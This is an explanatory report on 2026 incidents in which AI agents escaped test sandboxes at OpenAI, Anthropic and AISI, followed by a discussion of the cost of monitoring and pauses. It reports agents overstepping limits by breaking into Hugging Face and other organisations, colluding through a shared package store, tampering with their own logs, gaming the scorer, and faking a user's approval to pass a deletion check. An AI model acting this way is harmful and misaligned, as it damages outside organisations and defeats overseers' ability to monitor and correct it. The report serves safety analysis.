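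*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also argues that most of the models grading the tests belong to the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

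### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make tests more like real use. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper dated 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations between users and an older ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A newer model then wrote the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The researchers could later check the forecast against what happened.

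The researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures. They also made forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. There were 13 comparable cases where the real rate had changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted 12 of them as a rise or a fall, and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts got 7 right. With this method, GPT-5.4 showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

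The method was less successful at predicting exact rates. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its predictions were no better than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of one form of cheating per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently. These differences are a bigger problem for an agent that depends on live systems for hours than for a chatbot that answers one message.

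They also set a detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent for new kinds of misbehaviour. That is 15 times the upper limit on clear dishonesty in staff use of Mythos Preview, so misbehaviour as rare as that dishonesty could easily go unseen. Old conversations also leave out work that nobody gave to older models because they weren't capable enough. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview included a week of real staff prompts and still missed the worst behaviour.

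### Does fixing each fault make the model safer?

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It therefore favours iterative deployment, in which a developer gives limited access, watches closely, pauses when something goes wrong, and widens access only after using the failure to improve its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model seems to support this approach. The company found the problem while access was limited, and says that models which did better on tests derived from real incidents also behaved more safely in use.

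thezvi praises OpenAI for the pause and for publishing a candid account. He also sees a big advantage in increasing abilities a little at a time, since the early failures are cheap warnings. But he thinks the approach works only if the developer uses the warnings to find and fix the underlying fault. A company that patches one symptom after another is, in his words, "sitting on a time bomb".

In this case, thezvi thinks the underlying fault is that the model puts finishing its task above its instructions and what the user obviously wants. OpenAI mentions training the model to remember instructions better, but he doubts that forgetting was the real problem. The attempt to retrieve private solutions supports his view, since the model wrote openly that it was getting around the security check. He also thinks the replay suggests that the safeguards mostly catch attempts and do not remove the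 tendency to make them.

Evidence from later Claude models gives some support to both sides. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training in response to incidents, and saw no severe misbehaviour of the same kind from the final version. Fable 5.1, released in September, probably got around restrictions less often than Mythos 5, the earlier model in the same line, but it still did so in at least one case. A check required the user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could delete something, and Anthropic found that the model had supplied a made-up quotation from the user. Retraining seems to have made such behaviour rarer and milder without removing its cause.

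A developer can also misread its own progress, because it can fix only the faults it notices. In an invented example, a model has ten faults that leave obvious traces and ten that don't. A period of staff use reveals nine of the obvious faults and one of the hidden ones, and the developer repairs all ten. If a second period reveals the same share of each type, it will find 1.8 faults on average, 0.9 of each type. Discoveries have fallen by 82 per cent, but the number of faults has fallen by only half, and nine of the remaining ten are hidden. Finding fewer faults in the second period is therefore weak evidence that the problem is solved.

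thezvi raises a related worry about escapes from sandboxes. Developers have learned of many of them because the models reported that they had finished their tasks. If a model escaped for another reason and kept quiet about it, the developer might never find out. He also suggests that when misbehaviour is frequent, the right response may be to abandon the training run and start again, because further correction could teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. He concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar. OpenAI itself sounded less confident by September, when it doubted that the industry could keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports.

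### How many failures can a developer afford?

Learning from use means accepting some failures. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a developer needs enough use for it to happen three times on average. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 trials, that takes the 30,000 trials shown in the table. Those three cases would do little harm in a sealed sandbox, but in staff use each one affects real systems.

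That is acceptable if staff can notice the damage and undo it. When an early version of Mythos Preview stopped other people's evaluation jobs, for instance, the researchers lost time and computing power but could run the jobs again. Limited access keeps such losses small, and the developer learns something it could not easily have learned from a test. Anthropic similarly urged its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

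A model's failures can be irreversible even if the model stays inside the company. OpenAI, for example, could not take back the contest entry. That leak did little harm, but stolen weights would be just as hard to recover. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a hidden deployment, or an attempt to poison a successor's training, could happen long before a model's public release, so tests of the final version would come too late to prevent it.

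Even one failure like these would be too many, so a developer can't wait for staff use to reveal how often they happen. It needs barriers that hold even if the model tries to break them, and tests that simulate the opportunity for such a failure without the real stakes. These tests are weaker evidence when the model recognises them, and high-stakes scenarios were among those that Mythos Preview most often recognised as tests.

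## When has isolation failed?

In 2026, models reached outside systems from training or test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's agents broke out of sandboxes that the company had tried to seal. Anthropic's models found an internet connection left open by mistake. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of them used it against real people and organisations.

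### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The behaviour behind the July break-in at Hugging Face first appeared in training runs in May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet from files stored online, although its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept working and tried to get online through the internal package store that the sandboxes shared. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

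Four days later, on 12 May, another agent lacked a file it needed and reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have it. It left a note in the store asking for the file. Other agents came across notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login for fetching packages, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

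By 26 May, agents had also used information from the board to help them find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run went online through a service that gave some research jobs limited web access. They found publicly exposed credentials belonging to six Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach, but models still in training were already using other people's accounts six weeks before it.

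Staff saw some of this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, and found that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route to other systems. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before when the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

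On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. Responders then found an administrator account that agents had created, along with altered settings. OpenAI took the store offline, withdrew the shared login, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and reported it to the software's maker. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt store.

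The responders had treated the episode as a software fault and repaired it competently, but they had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

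### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof that it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access.

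Tens of thousands of agents started work in these tests. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public with its filters on.

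On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the rebuilt store. More than 50 agents found this new board within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it, sending one another over 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of the board's work assignments during the periods when it was active. Agents developed conventions for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's plans, but they often got in each other's way.

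On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it at first, but the agent then reached the internet by exploiting the package store, which had its own permitted connection.

The next day, an agent found in a public dataset 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and posted them on the board. Agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. On 11 July they made the company's servers disclose internal secrets, then ran their own commands on the servers. By that afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server to administrator-level control in several clusters.

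Altogether, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a limited amount of private data. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts and its staff messaging system. One agent proposed a change to private source code, but it never went into use. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

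The attack also affected other organisations. Agents used a customer's account at an unnamed storage company to hold stolen credentials and attack files. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched further attacks from there, although Modal's own platform was not compromised. In its running disclosure of late July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had entered four accounts on four outside services during the incident, two of them only to read.

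The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to regain administrator control of the store, then took over a research cluster and reached some of its cloud credentials. The second model had not helped steal the keys. A test environment that earlier agents have broken into can therefore be unsafe for testing the next model, even if that model could not have found the way in by itself.

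### What were the agents trying to do?

OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was somewhat cautiously working out what it could do.

The outside investigators agree that the attack was meant to help with the test, but they think the agents were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so most of them had little need to steal one. But some had read the research paper behind ExploitGym, which says that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended weakness. They concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work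 and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents then put most of their effort into making a calculated flag look legitimate. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent obtained its flag. The calculated flags would have passed, so nothing the agents did at Hugging Face could have improved their scores.

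OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but the company's shorter account also describes how focused they were on the scorer. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the incentive by keeping the answers off the internet, but it is much harder to stop agents from speculating about how someone will grade them.

Impossible tasks contributed a good deal. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The remaining 7 per cent came from the other 700. For an average task in each group, that works out as

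(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had given some of them far more than its customers can buy, in order to measure the most that the models could do.

Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden original and studying the outputs. Instead, it got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later found in its records that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply in one of these runs. OpenAI believes that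 agents generalised this communication from exercises in which they were supposed to collaborate.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

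More than 90 per cent of the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. A developer can't use that figure to estimate how often the model would join an attack in general, because agents usually found the board when they were stuck and already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never used it.

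### Can investigators trust the records?

Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. The outside investigators found that at least 20 per cent of the agents whose records they examined showed a clear interest in doing so. About 7 per cent succeeded to some extent, by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and in the reasoning they saw, the agents always meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than a person.

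The two reports differ on how far this went. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The reports may be describing different logs, but neither resolves the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because developers rely on these records to reconstruct what an agent did, and a faked result that fools a scorer might also mislead a human reviewer.

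The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions that the investigation would cover, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

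The investigators also had only six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, although it was one of the models involved. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reviewing. The count of messages on the board is fairly reliable because the investigators had a copy of the board. Their account of the agents' motive depends more on interpretation, but many passages of the agents' reasoning support it.

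### Why did nobody stop the tests?

OpenAI already had monitors that could have raised the alarm, but it was using them on training runs and staff coding work, not on these tests.

In its July disclosure, OpenAI said it had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in deployment because it was testing hacking skills. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, but a much weaker reason to go without a monitor that only watches and alerts, since such a monitor would not have lowered any agent's score. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the records. In these early experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

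The tests had some monitoring, since ordinary security tools produced the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. But no rule required anyone to stop a test when its agents went beyond their limits.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Its investigators had trouble using commercial AI models for this work because the models' safeguards didn't distinguish between responding to an attack and carrying one out. They used an open-weight Chinese model on their own computers instead.

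OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to its own agents, 11 days after they had regained internet access. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

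OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and eventually removed the package store from the research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It later paused other training, added the new barriers and widened its monitoring.

OpenAI is also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who must approve its restart. It is building tools to halt a whole category of tests at once. In training, graders now reward agents for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken, and new exercises teach agents not to accept instructions from strangers. These changes address the causes more directly than repairs to the package store, but OpenAI has yet to show how well they work against kinds of misbehaviour it has not seen before.

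### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and that the company stopped all its hacking tests that day, when it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

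The tests were capture-the-flag exercises in which Anthropic gave Claude a fictional scenario and told it to find a piece of secret information on another machine. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

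In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

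Mythos 5 found instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a nonexistent software package. It created a malicious package with that name and published it in a public registry. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it went to great lengths to get one, including several failed attempts to obtain money for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that computer to get further into the security company's systems.

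Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic says the model fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed about its environment.

In the last of the three incidents, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

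Anthropic informed Irregular and two of the three affected organisations on 27 July, but had not yet managed to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed anything, whereas Hugging Face had found and stopped its intruder before OpenAI got in touch. A developer can't count on the organisations its models attack to tell it that something has gone wrong.

Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while assembling records for METR to review. It says its first search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of records from tests where internet access was also open. The case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and read personal information. The model treated its actions as authorised, and tried to abandon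 the task when it found that it could not reach its target.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is more reassuring than the first search, but a search of any size can find only the kinds of case it was designed to detect. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light because the company was preparing evidence for outsiders.

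All four cases occurred in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This fits Anthropic's explanation that the problem was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular said that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments.

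The operational explanation does not cover everything, though. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that its more advanced models respond better when a target turns out to be real. By September, it was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Four cases can't establish a trend, and these four do not fit the July suggestion neatly, since Mythos 5 is newer than both Opus models.

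After the July discoveries, Anthropic committed to more continuous monitoring of its tests, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside partners. It also concluded that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained what was in scope.

### The UK institute's open tests

AISI, which evaluates new models for the British government, wanted to see what they could do in a realistic hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. No barrier separated the agents from the internet, and no setting was faulty.

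On 28 July, the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, dates the activity to 25–28 July. It describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says no real-world harm is known to have resulted.

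AISI identified five factors that may have contributed. One was that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Some of the behaviour was potentially deceptive, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not anticipated how severe it would be. AISI opened an investigation within an hour of the discovery, according to Cyber Daily, and ended the tests it was running.

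AISI's ten runs out of 122 come to about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent. Anthropic's first search found trouble in only 6 of 141,006 runs, or roughly 1 in 23,500. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because the tasks and models were different. Anthropic has not said how many of its runs had an open connection. Still, AISI's figure is a reason not to take Anthropic's low rate as a sign of restraint, because the models in most of its runs may have had no opportunity to misbehave.

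### Breakouts, mistakes and deliberate access

| Case | Isolation intended | What failed | What the models reached | Who noticed, and when | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | No internet for many tasks; agents kept apart | A flaw in the package store; a shared login; a warning that staff did not escalate | The internet and, in a separate run, Hugging Face users' accounts | An OpenAI team, in late May | Repairs to the store in early July, after an outage |
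| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, July | No direct internet; agents kept apart | Unknown software flaws; no monitoring of reasoning; weak response to alerts | Hugging Face, accounts on other services, OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, on 19 July | Package store removed; new barriers, monitoring and rules for stopping a test |
| Anthropic's four cases, from January | No internet | An open connection that nobody had checked; no live monitoring | Systems of outside organisations | Anthropic, in July and August | More monitoring; stricter checks on partners |
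| AISI's runs, 25–28 July | None from the internet | No explicit limits on what agents could do there | Real people and organisations, without known harm | AISI, on 28 July | Tests ended |

The causes require different remedies. OpenAI's agents got out through unknown flaws in a service that the tests needed. Checking the settings would not have stopped them, because the sandboxes were connected as the company intended. To prevent another such breakout, a company has to remove the service, put a second barrier behind it, or find the flaws before its agents do.

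In Anthropic's case, stronger sandbox software would have made little difference, because no model had to break anything to get online. Someone could have discovered the mistake with almost no effort by trying to open a website from inside the test environment before the exercise began.

Neither remedy works for a test that needs the internet, so the developer has to rely on instructions and monitoring. The behaviour of Opus 4.7 and of the agents at Hugging Face suggests that instructions alone are not enough. The instructions for ExploitGym also made clear that only the intended weakness counted, and the agents responded by trying to hide that they had used something else.

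Live monitoring would have been useful in every case, since it doesn't depend on knowing in advance how an agent will get out. AISI noticed the activity within about three days. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident and about seven months to find the one from January. Even three days can be too long, because the agents at Hugging Face spread from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's new target is to pause the work within an hour of detecting a serious violation, which would be well within that time, provided the monitor detects the first step.

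## What does stricter containment cost?

To pause a misbehaving agent within an hour, a developer needs monitors that run whenever its agents do. These monitors use chips that could otherwise be used for research. Stricter containment also takes engineers away from other work, and research stops whenever a barrier turns out to be too weak.

### The computing power that monitors use

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model, as opposed to changing its weights. If agents use 100 units of computing power, the company therefore needs about 120 units in all. With a fixed budget of 100 units, it can afford

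100 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83

units of agents' work, or about 17 per cent less than without monitoring.

The loss across a whole company should be smaller, because much of its computing isn't monitored inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, chips also have to calculate the changes to the weights. If monitored inference made up half of a company's computing, the same work would take 110 units of computing instead of 100, so the company could do about 9 per cent less work with the chips it has.

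OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, but doesn't say by how much. One likely reason is that its investigators, which use more compute than its detectors, examine only what the detectors flag. Hacking exercises probably trigger the investigators more often than mathematics problems do.

A rival that doesn't use monitoring saves this money. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year and all of it goes into monitored inference. A 20 per cent overhead then leaves the company about three months behind where it would be without monitoring. The gap doesn't grow unless the overhead rises.

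### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in the summer after their models attacked outside systems. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's announcement of 31 August described a narrower pause, covering higher-risk training environments. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, according to the Associated Press. In the autumn, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay.

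| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | Has it resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July breach | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools with internet access | Work without such tools | Workload by workload, some only after further changes |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Work on security and monitoring | Yes, at first on a smaller scale |
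| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new controls | Astra work that met them | Partly by 18 August |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Yes, but some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and other tool use with its most capable models | Not specified | Unclear; OpenAI wanted additional safeguards first |
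| Anthropic, from 23 July | Hacking tests | The search of old test records | Internal tests had live blocking by late August; unclear for outside tests |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Higher-risk training environments | Not specified | The pause lasted several weeks |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller internal research and development | No; January at the earliest |

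Some of these periods overlap, so adding them together would overstate the time lost. A pause in one kind of work also frees staff and chips for other work. Even so, OpenAI said its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said at a security conference in August that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

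OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It decided on 28 September to halt the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company had already paid to train the model, and a halt at that stage also delays the income from it.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted at least six more weeks to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay did not follow an incident, and the company would extend it if necessary. It had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, mostly from teams that train and run models. Mathur reports that more than 100 others are making the same move, including senior technical leaders. The company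 has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. The people doing this work would otherwise be making the next model more capable.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders cannot check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic released other new models in September and on 9 November, so the delay cost little in immediate sales. Any loss would come later, when the postponed model would have been ready.

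### Safety researchers wait as well

Safety researchers need access to the models they are trying to make safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries developers. It describes today's models as a rich source of evidence about how to build AI well and what goes wrong. A strict sandbox can cut researchers off from that evidence just when a new model starts to behave differently from the last one.

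OpenAI's August pause probably delayed some safety work. The company moved safety work to its new environments first, but some of it had presumably stopped along with everything else. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If so, holding back a capable model will delay some of the tools meant to contain it.

Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by exempting safety and security work from its 14-day rule for research on successors. Staff can use a new model for that work during the wait, once the company has confirmed that the model is safe for internal use. But much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a training method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also better at long tasks. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects are exempt.

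### False alarms and lost help

Monitors also interrupt agents that have done nothing wrong. OpenAI warns customers that its safeguards for Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's API stops.

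Long tasks are vulnerable because every step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in 10,000. A task of 100 steps then has about a 1 per cent chance of an interruption, but for a task of 1,000 steps the chance is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or nearly 10 per cent. An agent that works overnight may therefore lose several hours to a monitor that seems very accurate when judged one step at a time.

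Some of the lost work would have improved security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its restrictions will keep some businesses and government agencies from using the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems. The restrictions don't apply to attackers who use other models.

A company's staff have to do without the newest model for a while. Anthropic's figures on how much of its code Claude writes and how long its agents work suggest how much its staff rely on its models. But Anthropic reports these figures itself, and they measure how much work the models do, not how much they speed up research. A company's agents could write ten times as much code while its experiments finish only slightly sooner.

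The research time lost by isolating a new model grows with its improvement over the model it replaces. Suppose the new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one does. In a 14-day wait, staff using the old model do work that would have taken 14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose only about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose seven days.

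A small test group also finds faults more slowly. A fault that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 tasks would probably show up within 30,000 tasks. If each person gives the model 50 tasks a day, a group of 20 needs 30 days to get through that many, while 2,000 employees would need less than a day.

### How a delay can help a rival

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but only about 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead, so the delay matters much more in competition with OpenAI and Google than with China.

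Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic also warned investors in its stock-market filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

Rivals may not wait for a company that adopts stricter containment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's plans, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But releases are weak evidence of whether Google slowed its training, and Anthropic also kept releasing models.

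Competition can also weaken the safety case for pausing. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In its revised policy, the company argued that if one developer paused while others trained and deployed models without strong protections, this could lead to "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose influence over the technology.

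This argument is strongest when the pause is long and the rival really is less careful. It is a weak reason to skip a 24-hour review, which adds almost no delay in a race measured in months. It can also become self-fulfilling if every company assumes the others won't wait. Anthropic seems less committed to the argument now than in February, since it delayed pretraining without waiting for other companies to do the same. A spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". Some employees at the leading companies told Mills they still fear executives will put profit first.

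The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of such races by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Two developers each decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize at all. Four situations can result:

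- Both developers pause.
- Both race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will not.
- The leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up.

An agreement helps most in the third situation, because each side already wants to wait and only needs assurance that the other will too. In the second, either side would gain by breaking the agreement, so an outside authority would have to enforce it. OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, which looks like the third situation, but endorsing the essay doesn't commit them to a delay. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public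 would not change the pace of work inside the companies.

### What common limits would change

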